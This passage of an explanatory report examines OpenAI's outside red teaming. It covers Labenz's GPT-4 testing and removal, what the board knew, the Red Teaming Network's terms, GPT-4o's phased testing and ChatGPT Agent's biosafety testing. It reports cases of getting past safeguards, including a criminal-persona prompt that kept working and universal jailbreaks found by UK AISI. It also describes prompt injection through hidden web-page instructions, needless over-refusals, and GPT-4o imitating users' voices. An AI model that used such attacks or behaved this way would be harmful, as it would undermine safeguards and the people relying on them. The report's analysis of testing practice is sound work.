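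In both tellings, Labenz says that the early model did whatever he asked, that OpenAI wouldn't explain its safety plans, and that he thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release but worried about the next model. The November version adds the director and Labenz's removal from the testing program, and his word is the only evidence for these additions. He also warns that his memory of the meeting may have changed because he has gone over it so often.

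### His later view of OpenAI

Labenz's opinion of OpenAI began to improve within weeks of his removal. At the end of November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 had been ready since August. He inferred that the company had deliberately chosen to test its safeguards on a weaker model, though he admitted that nobody there had told him so. On the first day, he tried his old red-team prompts on ChatGPT. Users were already finding ways around its refusals, but this took some effort and creativity, unlike with the "-safety" version.

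He emailed the team to say so and got a friendly reply. In a later message, he warned that showing testers alarming behaviour and telling them nothing could harm the testers' mental health and radicalise some of them. As he remembers it, OpenAI answered that it had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently. This private reply is the closest OpenAI has come to responding about his treatment. Neither the company nor any director appears to have answered his account in public.

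Events in 2023 reassured Labenz further. Altman spoke openly about possible disaster. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, and joined other companies at the White House in committing to independent testing of models before release. Labenz had asked for independent audits in his red-team report. By August he was writing to Rob Wiblin, the host at 80,000 Hours, that it was hard to imagine "a much better game board", because the leaders of the main AI companies took the dangers seriously.

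Much of the evidence that changed Labenz's mind came from promises and public statements, and some of it was only months old. The launch was better evidence because he could test ChatGPT himself. The six-month wait before GPT-4's release was also better evidence, because he thought OpenAI would not have accepted it if the company had cared only about money.

During the red teaming, Labenz had reported a prompt that openly told GPT-4 to act as a criminal and trick someone into revealing personal information. He tried it again on every new version in 2023, and each time it worked, he emailed OpenAI. The staff thanked him and said they would add it to the pile. A new version that November refused the prompt, but it still complied when he left out the obvious references to crime. OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it could detect such fraud on a large scale.

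By the end of 2023, Labenz thought OpenAI's safety work was serious and its products excellent, and he had come to accept its argument that releasing models gradually gave society time to adjust. But he still believed its models were improving faster than its ability to control them. He wanted the company to reconsider its goal of building AI that could outperform people at nearly everything, which it had recently made its first core value.

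### What the directors knew about GPT-4

Labenz's meeting shows, at most, what one director knew in the autumn of 2022. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also sat on the board and knew about GPT-4, so the question is how much the outside directors knew.

Labenz thought an OpenAI director who did not bother to try GPT-4 had failed in an obvious duty, but also that Altman should have made it clear how important the model was. It is less certain that Altman failed to do this than that the director had not tried the model. Labenz himself had found that people at OpenAI were unsure how important GPT-4 was, and Altman may have described it accurately to a director who was busy with other work.

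Helen Toner, who was on the board until the crisis, gave a more serious account in May 2024. She told The TED AI Show that the directors had not known in advance about the launch of ChatGPT and learned of it on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She also said Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases had lied outright. Labenz had guessed in his essay that Altman probably had not been "outright lying".

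Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* quotes Toner as saying that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information, on multiple occasions, about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, they had almost no way of knowing how well those processes worked. Labenz had asked a director to find out exactly that. If the director asked management, Toner's account suggests the answer may not have been reliable.

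ChatGPT came out about a month after Labenz's conversation with the director. If Toner is right that the board learned of the launch on Twitter, nothing the director did in that month led OpenAI to tell the board beforehand. But Toner was in open conflict with Altman and was defending the decision to fire him. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reports that OpenAI told the podcast it was disappointed she "continues to revisit these issues".

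*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter article on the dismissal, says that in a separate incident Microsoft, OpenAI's main business partner, tested GPT-4 in India without a safety committee's approval, and that Altman failed to tell the board. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site and so a weak source on a court case, reports that the incident came up in testimony and was one of the warning signs that led the directors to act. One witness reportedly said that the model posed no great risk in this case but that OpenAI needed safety processes people would reliably follow.

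The testimony came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused Altman and others of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to make money. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, were among the witnesses, according to Fortune (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley testified that the directors were hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She also described growing doubts that the nonprofit board really oversaw the business, at a time when she expected the safety stakes to rise.

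Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had worked under Altman and briefly replaced him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person". Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) notes that such criticism of Altman was not new, and that witnesses also attacked Musk's temper and technical competence.

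The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about what OpenAI owed to its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman kept the directors properly informed about GPT-4.

These accounts make Labenz's story more plausible, because several company insiders describe directors who struggled to get reliable information. They don't confirm that his meeting took place or that the director had not used GPT-4. A board could also be badly informed about product launches and still have been able to try a model.

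### Whether the dismissal was about safety

Labenz asked in the title of his essay whether he got Altman fired, and answered near the top, "I don't think so". He thought his complaint had at most planted a seed, and that he was probably not the only person to raise such a concern. He guessed that some directors had distrusted Altman for a while and acted when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, briefly joined them.

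Wiblin told listeners that basically every party to the dispute denied it was about a specific disagreement over safety, and acknowledged that this was in some tension with Labenz's explanation. He also disclosed that McCauley sat on the board of the foundation that sponsored 80,000 Hours, and said this had given him no inside knowledge.

The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. A committee of OpenAI's new board had hired the firm in December 2023. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors' decision resulted from a breakdown in trust between them and Altman, and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but without a full inquiry and without giving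 Altman a chance to respond.

The summary of the review states only that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Fortune (2024) interpreted the review as finding that the board should not have fired him, but a board can have the right to dismiss someone without being obliged to. Outsiders have only the summary, which OpenAI released on the same day its board announced its full confidence in Altman.

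The review does not necessarily contradict Toner's complaint. WilmerHale ruled out concerns about OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but its list did not include statements to the board. Directors could have lost trust in Altman because of what he told them about safety processes, even if they had no objection to any particular product. Labenz's experience would fit that reading. He did not object to the release of GPT-4, but he was alarmed that someone responsible for overseeing it had never used it.

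### Confidentiality and the missing route to the board

OpenAI had good reasons to remove a tester who discussed GPT-4 with outsiders. The model was secret, and if competitors had heard a reliable description of it, they could have learned that such performance was possible. That could have sped up the race that OpenAI was worried about. Even if Labenz's friends were trustworthy, OpenAI had not chosen them, and it could hardly let each tester decide whom to tell.

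Labenz knew of no approved way to reach anyone above the project team. He had put his questions to the team and warned them that he would go further, but they gave him no one else to contact. He reached a director only because his friends could introduce him. If OpenAI had given every tester a confidential contact on the board at the start, he could have raised the same concern without describing GPT-4 to anyone outside the company. That contact would not have given him the independent opinion he also needed on whether his alarm was reasonable, but OpenAI could have appointed an outside adviser under the same duty of secrecy.

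A contact would have helped little if the director had still relied on the project team to judge the complaint. Labenz had criticised that team's work, and the director stopped communicating with him after hearing the team's opinion of his conduct. Whether he had been indiscreet had no bearing on whether the safeguards worked. The director could have checked Labenz's main claim independently by asking for access to the "-safety" version and trying a few prompts.

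Labenz wanted red-teaming organisations to write protections into their agreements with AI companies, and the government to establish that a company can't cut off testers for reporting concerns. A rule that broad could protect someone who gave a secret model's details to a competitor and claimed to be reporting a concern. A narrower rule could protect reports to directors or a regulator and let companies remove people who talk to anyone else. The narrower rule would have covered his meeting with the director but not his conversations with friends.

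He also proposed that developers of the largest models should have to allow continuous public red teaming during training, while keeping their training methods secret. Testers would then have no secret to betray, and the public would know what upcoming models could do. But OpenAI and the tester who reported him both valued secrecy as protection against a race, and public testing would give that up. It would also let malicious users try a model before its safeguards were ready.

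OpenAI had a chance to give testers a route to the board in the terms of the Red Teaming Network, which it opened to applicants a year after Labenz's testing. In March 2024, along with the WilmerHale summary, OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for all employees and contractors. A paid tester might count as a contractor, but an unpaid volunteer like Labenz probably would not.

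## The terms of the Red Teaming Network

OpenAI opened applications to the Red Teaming Network on 19 September 2023, six months after it released GPT-4. That July, OpenAI and other US companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to let independent experts test their AI systems before release. OpenAI described the Network's terms in a short public call, followed by questions and answers for applicants. Members presumably signed separate agreements for their project work, so their actual terms may have been more detailed.

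### A standing pool

OpenAI wanted the Network to be a pool of experts it could call on at any time, in place of "one-off engagements and selection processes prior to major model deployments". Members could test a new model at various stages of its development or examine one area of a model that was already on sale.

A chemist who finds a problem early gives the company months to deal with it. If she finds it the week before a launch, the company may have to choose between a delay and a hurried repair. Testing after release is also useful because the member sees the product people actually use.

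A pool also makes it easier for one person to test successive models and check whether old problems remain. Roya Pakzad could report that GPT-4's stereotypes persisted because she had tried later versions. OpenAI told applicants it would "emphasize new perspectives" in later campaigns, so it would not necessarily ask the same people back. New testers are more likely to find new problems, but OpenAI didn't explain how it would balance that against the benefit of keeping earlier testers.

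### Fields and selection criteria

OpenAI listed 26 fields, twice as many as in the GPT-4 system card, and said it was open to others. Most of the system card's fields reappeared, but nuclear risk did not, although the new list included physics. The additions included child safety, privacy, finance, biometrics, anthropology and linguistics.

Two of the additions, persuasion and steganography (hiding a message so others don't notice it), matched evaluations OpenAI had already built. It gave six of these as examples for people writing their own. In one, a model tries to trick another model into saying a secret word, and in another it tries to talk a model into donating money. The steganography tests include passing secret messages without another AI system detecting them. Because models play both sides, staff can repeat such tests easily, but the results don't show whether a person would fall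 for the same trick, which a psychologist could help find out.

The selection criteria were demonstrated expertise or experience in a relevant field, a passion for improving AI safety, and no conflicts of interest. OpenAI also wanted people from different countries and traditionally underrepresented groups, and people who spoke more than one language. These preferences address some of the bias OpenAI had admitted in its group of GPT-4 testers. People whom nobody at OpenAI knew could also apply if they heard about the open call.

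Applicants did not need technical ability or experience with language models, so a social worker or a nurse could apply. But this could also repeat a problem Labenz had described, in which testers who wrote poor prompts underestimated GPT-4. OpenAI didn't offer any training in its call for applicants. Ahmad and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's instructions to red teamers might cover a model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards and how to use the testing interface. That is more guidance than Labenz remembers getting, though a tester could know all of it and still write poor prompts.

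OpenAI did not define "conflict of interest." The phrase most obviously covers someone who works for a competitor, but it could also cover a customer or the owner of a company that sells safety tools. A strict reading might have excluded Labenz and Paul Röttger from the GPT-4 cohort, even though their businesses had given them useful experience. It is also unclear whether OpenAI counted its own payments as a conflict. A member who hopes for more paid projects has some reason to avoid annoying the company, and this incentive is stronger in a standing pool than it was for people recruited to test one model.

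### Time and pay

OpenAI would agree on the hours with each member, and said these could be as few as 5 to 10 a year. The GPT-4 testers had worked 10 to 40 hours each, according to Murgia. A Network of 100 members working five hours each would supply 500 hours a year, the low end of the estimate for 50 GPT-4 testers.

Five hours is enough for a lawyer to check a batch of answers about contract law, but probably too little for open-ended exploration. Andrew White changed his mind twice about GPT-4's abilities in chemistry over several months, and with five hours he would probably have reported an opinion he later dropped. A low minimum lets busy people take part, such as practising doctors who could never spend weeks on a model, and OpenAI could still ask others for more time.

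OpenAI would pay members for the time they spent on red teaming projects. It named no rate, and did not offer to pay members for being available or for talking to each other between projects. In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), by contrast, OpenAI stated a reward of $25,000 for the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five forbidden biology questions. A bounty like this pays for success, whereas a Network member would be paid for her time even if she found nothing.

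### Who is called, and for what

Membership did not guarantee work. OpenAI would choose members who suited each project, and it told applicants not to expect to test every new model. The call for applications offered members no way to propose a campaign or request access to a model that worried them, so a specialist in child safety might learn of a new product only when the public did.

Some selection is unavoidable, since an economist would be of little use in testing a model's knowledge of viruses. But the arrangement also means that OpenAI never has to remove a difficult member the way it removed Labenz, because it can stop inviting her to test models. She would have no way to tell whether OpenAI was punishing her or looking for new perspectives.

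Ahmad and colleagues write that outside experts have more freedom once a project begins. In exploratory campaigns, they often get open-ended instructions. More structured campaigns may fix the subjects, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format of the report.

Between campaigns, members could discuss "general red teaming practices and findings" with each other. This could help them share techniques, and a member might also ask another expert whether a result was as bad as it looked, if her NDA allowed her to describe it. The word "general" suggests that OpenAI did not have confidential details in mind.

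### What members may publish

Members of the Network could still publish their own research and take other work, but OpenAI warned in the main text of the call that involvement in its projects was "often" subject to an NDA or confidential "for an indefinite period". It stated without qualification in its answers to applicants that members did their Network work under an NDA. An applicant would have been wise to assume the stricter version, as the reports at the time did, including The Decoder's *OpenAI launches red teaming network to root out AI risks*.

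An indefinite period may end, but it has no end date, so a member couldn't count on being able to give interviews soon after a release, as the GPT-4 testers had done.

It can also be hard to separate a member's own research from her work on a project. Suppose a linguist finds that an unreleased model invents more facts in Swahili than in English. After the launch, she repeats the test on the public version and wants to publish the result, but she got the idea from confidential work. OpenAI didn't address this case in the call.

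OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes an appendix with excerpts from the company's agreements with outside parties that assess models before release. These are not the Network's contracts, and OpenAI published them two years after the Network began, though they may have been written earlier. Under one excerpt, assessors may use their work for non-commercial research but need OpenAI's written approval before they publish it. Confidential information includes the output of any version or snapshot not publicly available at the time of publication, so an answer from an early version could stay secret even after the finished model is released.

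Another excerpt is less restrictive, ending confidentiality for most information two years after OpenAI discloses it, though trade secrets stay protected for as long as they qualify as such. Researchers can publish academic work based on the public version without waiting. Under those terms, the linguist could publish her second test but would need approval to include the first. If Network members had similar contracts, they had more freedom than the call suggested.

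OpenAI also controlled the official account of what its testers found. It told applicants that it had published many red teaming findings in system cards and blog posts, but it did not promise to publish theirs. A member who thought a system card understated her results could not publish the transcripts to prove it. This matters because testers and OpenAI sometimes give different accounts. The public knows of the apparent conflict over GPT-4 and new chemical weapons because White spoke to the Financial Times, which an indefinite NDA might have prevented.

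### The Network and the GPT-4 cohort

The main changes from the GPT-4 cohort were open applications and a longer relationship with testers. The table compares the Network's published terms with what OpenAI, Murgia and Labenz have said about that cohort.

| | GPT-4 cohort | Red Teaming Network |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | OpenAI approached experts; Labenz asked to join | Open applications until 1 December 2023; OpenAI chose the members |
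| Timing | Before the release of one model | Various stages of development, and after release |
| Pay | About $100 an hour for most of those Murgia interviewed; Labenz was unpaid | Payment for time on projects; no published rate in the call |
| Secrecy | Secret before release; NDA terms unknown | NDA for project work, possibly with no end date |
| Control of scope | OpenAI chose the main fields | OpenAI chooses the projects and who works on each |
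| Publication | OpenAI wrote the system card; testers gave interviews after release | OpenAI decides which project findings to publish; members may publish their own research |
| Escalation | Labenz knew of no route past the project team | No route in the call |

The network made payment a stated term for everyone who took part in a project, which would have included a volunteer like Labenz. The secrecy rules also became clearer, though they may have become stricter too. OpenAI still controlled access, scope and the published results.

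### Concerns that the project team dismisses

OpenAI published the call less than a year after it removed Labenz for talking to outsiders. The call did not list any person or office a member could take a safety concern to if the project team would not act on it. OpenAI may have given members a contact after they joined.

OpenAI has since written rules for raising concerns, at first mainly for its own workforce. In April 2024 it opened an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line. In the October 2024 version of its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2024) defined its personnel as officers, employees and "extended workers". In the January 2026 revision, OpenAI (2026) added "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". This seems to cover a Network member working on a project, but it is less clear whether it covers one waiting to be called on. The policy does not name the Network, and OpenAI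 (2026) wrote only about employees when it announced the revision.

Under the new policy, a person can report a safety concern to OpenAI's compliance team, directly or through the Integrity Line. The team reviews it with subject experts and can pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's examples of suitable concerns include weak mitigations and gaps in red teaming, which fit Labenz's complaint quite well. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in AI, welcomed the separate process for safety concerns but found it unclear whether the experts would come from inside or outside the company.

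Such a process would have given Labenz somewhere to take his concerns without relying on a friend's contacts, but no right to reach a director. OpenAI describes the review as a check that the right people are deciding with enough information, not as a formal investigation. OpenAI still treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so a tester who described a secret model to a few trusted friends could still get in trouble. The tester could, however, report to a regulator or to Congress without telling OpenAI first.

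OpenAI forbids retaliation against people who use the policy in good faith. The most likely retaliation against a Network member would be to leave her out of later projects. She would struggle to prove why she was left out, because OpenAI had promised nobody regular work.

### Audits and independent research

OpenAI called the Network a complement to "externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits". In such an audit, someone outside the company sets the standard, and the auditor reports whether the company meets it. Network members work on questions that OpenAI has chosen, and OpenAI decides what to do with their answers, so they can help improve a model but are not in a position to certify it.

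Audits that OpenAI organises can have similar limits. In 2026, OpenAI arranged for four outside organisations to place assessors inside the company, but researchers complained that the access was much narrower than OpenAI had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Early reactions to the Network were mixed. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that the call for experts suggested OpenAI was getting ready to sell to large businesses, which would want their concerns about privacy, originality and copyright settled first. He thought OpenAI might be responding to complaints about errors in its products or stronger competition from Google. He approved of recruiting experts from outside AI, who could search for biases and ways around the safeguards. TechCrunch's *OpenAI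 launches a red teaming network to make its models more robust* (2023) reported that some critics did not think red teaming was enough, an objection Aviv Ovadya had made that spring.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) criticises company-run access more fully. It covers independent research on released products, which it distinguishes from OpenAI's invitation-only testing before release. AI companies' terms of service often forbid the prompts that safety researchers need to try, and companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. Some companies run access programmes for selected researchers, but the paper calls these an "inadequate substitute" for independent access because they represent too few communities, have too little money and depend on the company.

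OpenAI presented the Network as an addition to its Researcher Access Program, which gives researchers credits to use its products. The paper's objection to letting companies choose who takes part applies to both. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's employees helps people get into its programmes, and that applicants without such contacts may never hear back. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how OpenAI chose Network members. An open call reduces the advantage of personal contacts only if the staff who read the applications disregard those contacts.

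They proposed a safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosure. Companies could also let universities or nonprofits choose which researchers get protected accounts. Someone whom OpenAI had rejected, or who did not want to sign an NDA, could then test its released products and publish the results. A safe harbour would not give that person access to unreleased models, which is the main thing the Network offers.

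### Members, names and rates

After applications closed on 1 December 2023, OpenAI said it aimed to tell applicants the outcome by the end of the year and might open another round "in the near future". The original call still shows applications as closed.

OpenAI gave no membership total, list of members or hourly rate in the call. Lama Ahmad introduced the Network in a March 2024 talk, but OpenAI's summary of it includes no membership figures either. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) confirms that the company was still using the Network but does not give the number of members.

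According to the same report, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers on GPT-4o, a later model. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, which appears to make them a much more international group than the GPT-4 cohort. But OpenAI does not say how many of them belonged to the Network, and some members may have had no part in that campaign, so the figure can't be taken as the Network's membership.

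SiliconANGLE reported that members would remain anonymous. OpenAI's call contains no such promise, and the outlet may have been paraphrasing the warning about confidential projects. Some members may have identified themselves publicly or may be among the people OpenAI thanks in its system cards. Those acknowledgements show that someone tested a model, but not that they belong to the Network, because OpenAI can also ask people outside it to test models.

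A confidentiality clause may explain the missing pay rates. The agreements with outside assessors that OpenAI excerpted in 2025 make their own terms confidential. If Network members signed the same clause, they could not reveal what OpenAI paid them. OpenAI could publish a standard rate, though, without revealing anything about a model.

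## How outside testing has been organised since 2023

Three months after applications to the Network closed, OpenAI began giving outsiders access to GPT-4o, a model that can listen and speak as well as read and write. It answers speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024.

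A footnote in the card suggests that many of the testers belonged to the Network. It lists the testers' reported fields of expertise, which are the same 26 fields, in the same order, as in the Network's call for applications. OpenAI may have copied the testers' answers from the application form, or someone may simply have reused the list.

### GPT-4o in four phases

OpenAI split the testing into four phases and brought in more people as the safeguards improved.

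| Phase | Testers | Version | Input and output | Conversations | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development | Audio and text in; audio and text out | Single exchanges | Internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards | Audio, images and text in; audio and text out | Single exchanges and longer conversations | Internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with better safeguards | Audio, images and text in; audio, images and text out | Longer conversations | Internal tool |
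| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio and video in; audio out | Longer conversations in real time | Voice mode in the iPhone app |

The phases add up to 170 places, so some people probably took part more than once. This is useful because testers who have used an earlier version can tell whether a fix worked.

Starting with ten people also made sense, because ten testers can find most of the obvious faults in an early version. In the last phase, testers spoke to the model through the app, as customers would. A tester who submits one recording and gets one answer can't find out what happens when she interrupts the model or leaves the television on. OpenAI saw signs that background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions weakened the safeguards. It called the evidence anecdotal and was still working on remedies when it published the system card in August.

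### The copied voice

In rare cases, GPT-4o answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to. OpenAI attributes the discovery to "testing", and Ahmad and colleagues later credited it to red teaming. Neither OpenAI nor Ahmad and colleagues say who noticed it or in which phase it happened. The imitation probably happened because GPT-4o produces speech by continuing the conversation, which includes recordings of the user, and it sometimes continued in the wrong voice.

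Voice imitation can help fraudsters and would disturb ordinary users. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices made with actors. It also built a classifier that checks the audio as the model produces it and ends the conversation if the voice doesn't match. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms in English and about 5% in other languages were false, so it sometimes ended conversations needlessly.

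Nobody would have thought to test for this, or for GPT-4's ability to write in Base64. Ahmad and colleagues add that the testers' many voices and accents helped OpenAI build evaluations of whether the model works equally well for different speakers.

Speech also let the model guess things about the speaker. OpenAI wanted it to refuse if a user played a recording and asked how intelligent the speaker was, but it could describe an accent as long as it hedged. An early version handled such requests properly 60% of the time, and the released version 84%. This before-and-after comparison is an improvement in OpenAI's reporting, because its earlier chart of safety scores left out GPT-4-early.

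Red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information and conspiracy theories aloud, and worried that an emotional delivery would make them more convincing. OpenAI measured how much the voice changed people's party preferences in a study with more than 3,800 people in the US. Clips of the model speaking changed opinions 78% as much as clips made by humans, and conversations with it 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, almost none of the effect remained. OpenAI had provided no such measurement for GPT-4. The results might not apply to conspiracy theories, which the study did not cover.

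Two outside organisations also tested GPT-4o. METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, gave it 86 tasks in software, research and computer use, and found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people overseeing them, thought it unlikely that GPT-4o was capable of catastrophic scheming. Both organisations started after OpenAI had released a text-only version, so their findings came too late to affect that release.

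### How OpenAI plans a campaign

Ahmad and colleagues described OpenAI's method in November 2024, and the GPT-4o campaign fits it closely. OpenAI first chooses testers based on what it wants to know about the model and whose misuse it is worried about. Ideally, each subject should have a question about who might be harmed, how, and by whom. For law and medicine, the paper suggests asking whether the model has become overconfident and whether it invents more citations. A tester with such a question knows what to look for, and staff can tell afterwards whether she answered it.

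OpenAI next decides which version the testers will use. GPT-4o's testing phases covered both early and nearly finished versions. This avoids choosing between findings that may become obsolete and findings that arrive too late to act on, but it requires more testing.

The testers then need instructions, an interface and a format for their reports. A programming interface lets them send hundreds of prompts automatically. The consumer product shows what users will experience, and a feedback tool can display several answers to the same prompt side by side. The choice of interface also affects what they find. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling screen steers testers towards set tasks.

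In the last step, staff sort the results and turn some of them into evaluations. The method is sensible, but it covers how to collect findings in more detail than what OpenAI must do with them.

### Limits that OpenAI concedes

Ahmad and colleagues admit that a testing campaign only assesses a model at one moment, and that companies keep changing their models after release. Campaigns are also expensive, so smaller developers may not be able to run them on this scale. Turning findings into automated tests helps with both problems.

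The work can also harm the testers. They have to think like attackers and read disturbing material, and this may be harder on people from the groups that the material targets. The paper recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, but doesn't say which of these OpenAI had provided. Labenz had warned of distress caused by OpenAI's silence about its safety plans, which counselling would do little to relieve.

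Red teaming also produces hazardous information, because a criminal could use a tester's new way around the safeguards. OpenAI therefore wants strict control over who learns of it. This is a good reason to keep a working attack secret, but a weaker one for withholding how many attacks worked, since the public would learn a lot from that number and a criminal would learn very little.

The paper says that the commercial advantage testers get from early access needs attention, but it proposes no remedy. Strict confidentiality would reduce the advantage, since a tester couldn't publish or sell what she learned, but she would still know on launch day which research ideas were worth pursuing.

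The most serious limit on outside testing may be that it requires more and more expertise. As models improve, fewer people can tell whether an answer is right, and it takes more effort to get a harmful one. Andrew White could dismiss GPT-4's first chemical syntheses by counting atoms, but a later model's mistakes may be visible only to someone who has done the same experiment. Automated attacks can save experts time, but somebody still has to judge the difficult answers.

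Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Michael Feffer and others, subtitled "Silver bullet or security theater?", to support their point that red teaming is no panacea. They also thank Feffer for his comments. Security theatre means measures that reassure people without protecting them. The GPT-4o campaign was more than that, since it led to a classifier that cuts the model off when it speaks in the wrong voice, but a campaign can improve a product and still give false reassurance.

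The list of limits also leaves out Longpre and colleagues' main objection, that the company controls who gets access. More money or better instructions wouldn't change that. The paper comes closest to this objection in its conclusion, which recommends thresholds set from outside. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it set its own threshold and rated its own models. Under its Preparedness Framework, it would not deploy a model rated "high" risk until safeguards had lowered the rating to "medium".

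### The Network members who tested ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the clearest published description of Network members at work. ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, can browse websites, run code and use services such as a person's online storage. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it added the safeguards it requires for models that can.

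Sixteen Network members tried to get past those safeguards. All had doctorates relevant to biosafety and had taken part in earlier biological campaigns. They used a pre-launch version of the website, and each chose a scoring guide based on the ways OpenAI thought someone might build a weapon. They submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe. They also flagged 69 they thought were safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model had been needlessly cautious.

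Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says that before the launch it either fixed each problem or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it doesn't say how many it fixed. If it allowed most of the 16, it overruled the testers about what was dangerous.

OpenAI reused the testers' hardest prompts to measure the model without its outer layers of protection. The model responded safely to 88% of them, compared with 78% for an earlier model, o4-mini. For the rest, OpenAI relied on separate programs that monitor conversations about biology. For two days, OpenAI also passed the testers' conversations to the staff who enforce its rules, and they banned the account of every tester active in that period. This was a fairly easy test because the testers were attacking the system constantly, and someone who asked one harmful question a week would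 be harder to spot.

FAR.AI, a research group, tested the same safeguards for 40 hours over two weeks and found three weaknesses that defeated some but not all of the protective layers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had more success, finding seven universal attacks over four rounds. Universal attacks are methods that work on many different forbidden requests. All seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI says it fixed them.

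UK AISI had advantages that the individual experts lacked. It began on an earlier model with earlier safeguards, and it was allowed to read OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the company's monitoring programs. The results therefore don't show that the institute's staff were better testers, but they do suggest that deeper access helps testers find serious faults. A government institute is in a stronger position to ask for that access than a biologist who tests models for a few hours a year.

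### Individual experts and novices

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version trained to answer any request. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It answered knowledge questions almost as well as an expert but was less reliable at carrying out tasks, such as using a design program. The experts thought it would most help people with laboratory experience. Its errors could still waste months of a semi-experienced person's time and thousands of dollars.

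For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI tested novices, whereas for GPT-4 it had relied on specialists to judge how much the model would help amateurs. Network members without a biosafety background first tried out the method, then a contractor recruited people trained in other sciences. Each participant took two one-hour quizzes about dangerous biological agents, one using search engines and other ordinary resources, and the other using ChatGPT Agent as well.

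On one quiz, people with ChatGPT Agent scored 50.5% on average and those without it 44.7%. On the other, the averages were 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect. It had designed the study to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary), so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit. A quiz also can't show whether somebody could do the laboratory work. Still, this was a much better experiment than the comparison with search engines in GPT-4's system card, because it had a control condition and published numbers.

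In another part of the testing, SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, was giving ChatGPT Agent difficult questions when the agent's behaviour changed. It stopped working through long series of searches and began to answer after about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below those of an older model. These low scores may therefore be weak evidence about the agent that customers received.

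OpenAI limited its human red teaming of ChatGPT Agent to biological risk and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions on a web page for the agent to read. Several security companies did the prompt injection testing. The testers for the earlier GPT-4o had come from 26 fields. Concentrating on the worst dangers is defensible, but it leaves little work for experts such as sociologists and linguists.

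### A narrower meaning of red teaming

By November 2025, OpenAI had begun to divide outside testing into categories. In its statement on the subject, OpenAI describes independent evaluations, in which an organisation applies its own methods to a model; reviews of OpenAI's methods; and "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists try the model on realistic tasks and fill in a survey. It says probing differs from red teaming, which aims to stress test particular safeguards.

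Under this definition, much of what the GPT-4 cohort did wasn't red teaming. White was exploring what the model could do with chemistry tools, and Lauren Kahn was comparing GPT-4 with Google. OpenAI promised clearer terms in 2023, and this is probably the closest it has come to providing them. The new labels make results easier to interpret. An expert who gets a dangerous answer while probing a model without safeguards has learned what the model can do, whereas a red teamer who gets the same answer from the finished product has found a flaw in its safeguards.

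A review of methods is useful when outsiders lack the resources to repeat a test. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security. Few outside groups have the equipment to do this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its procedure and evidence instead. It changed the procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had accepted and gave reasons for rejecting others. OpenAI gave no such public response to the forecasters who had advised it to delay GPT-4.

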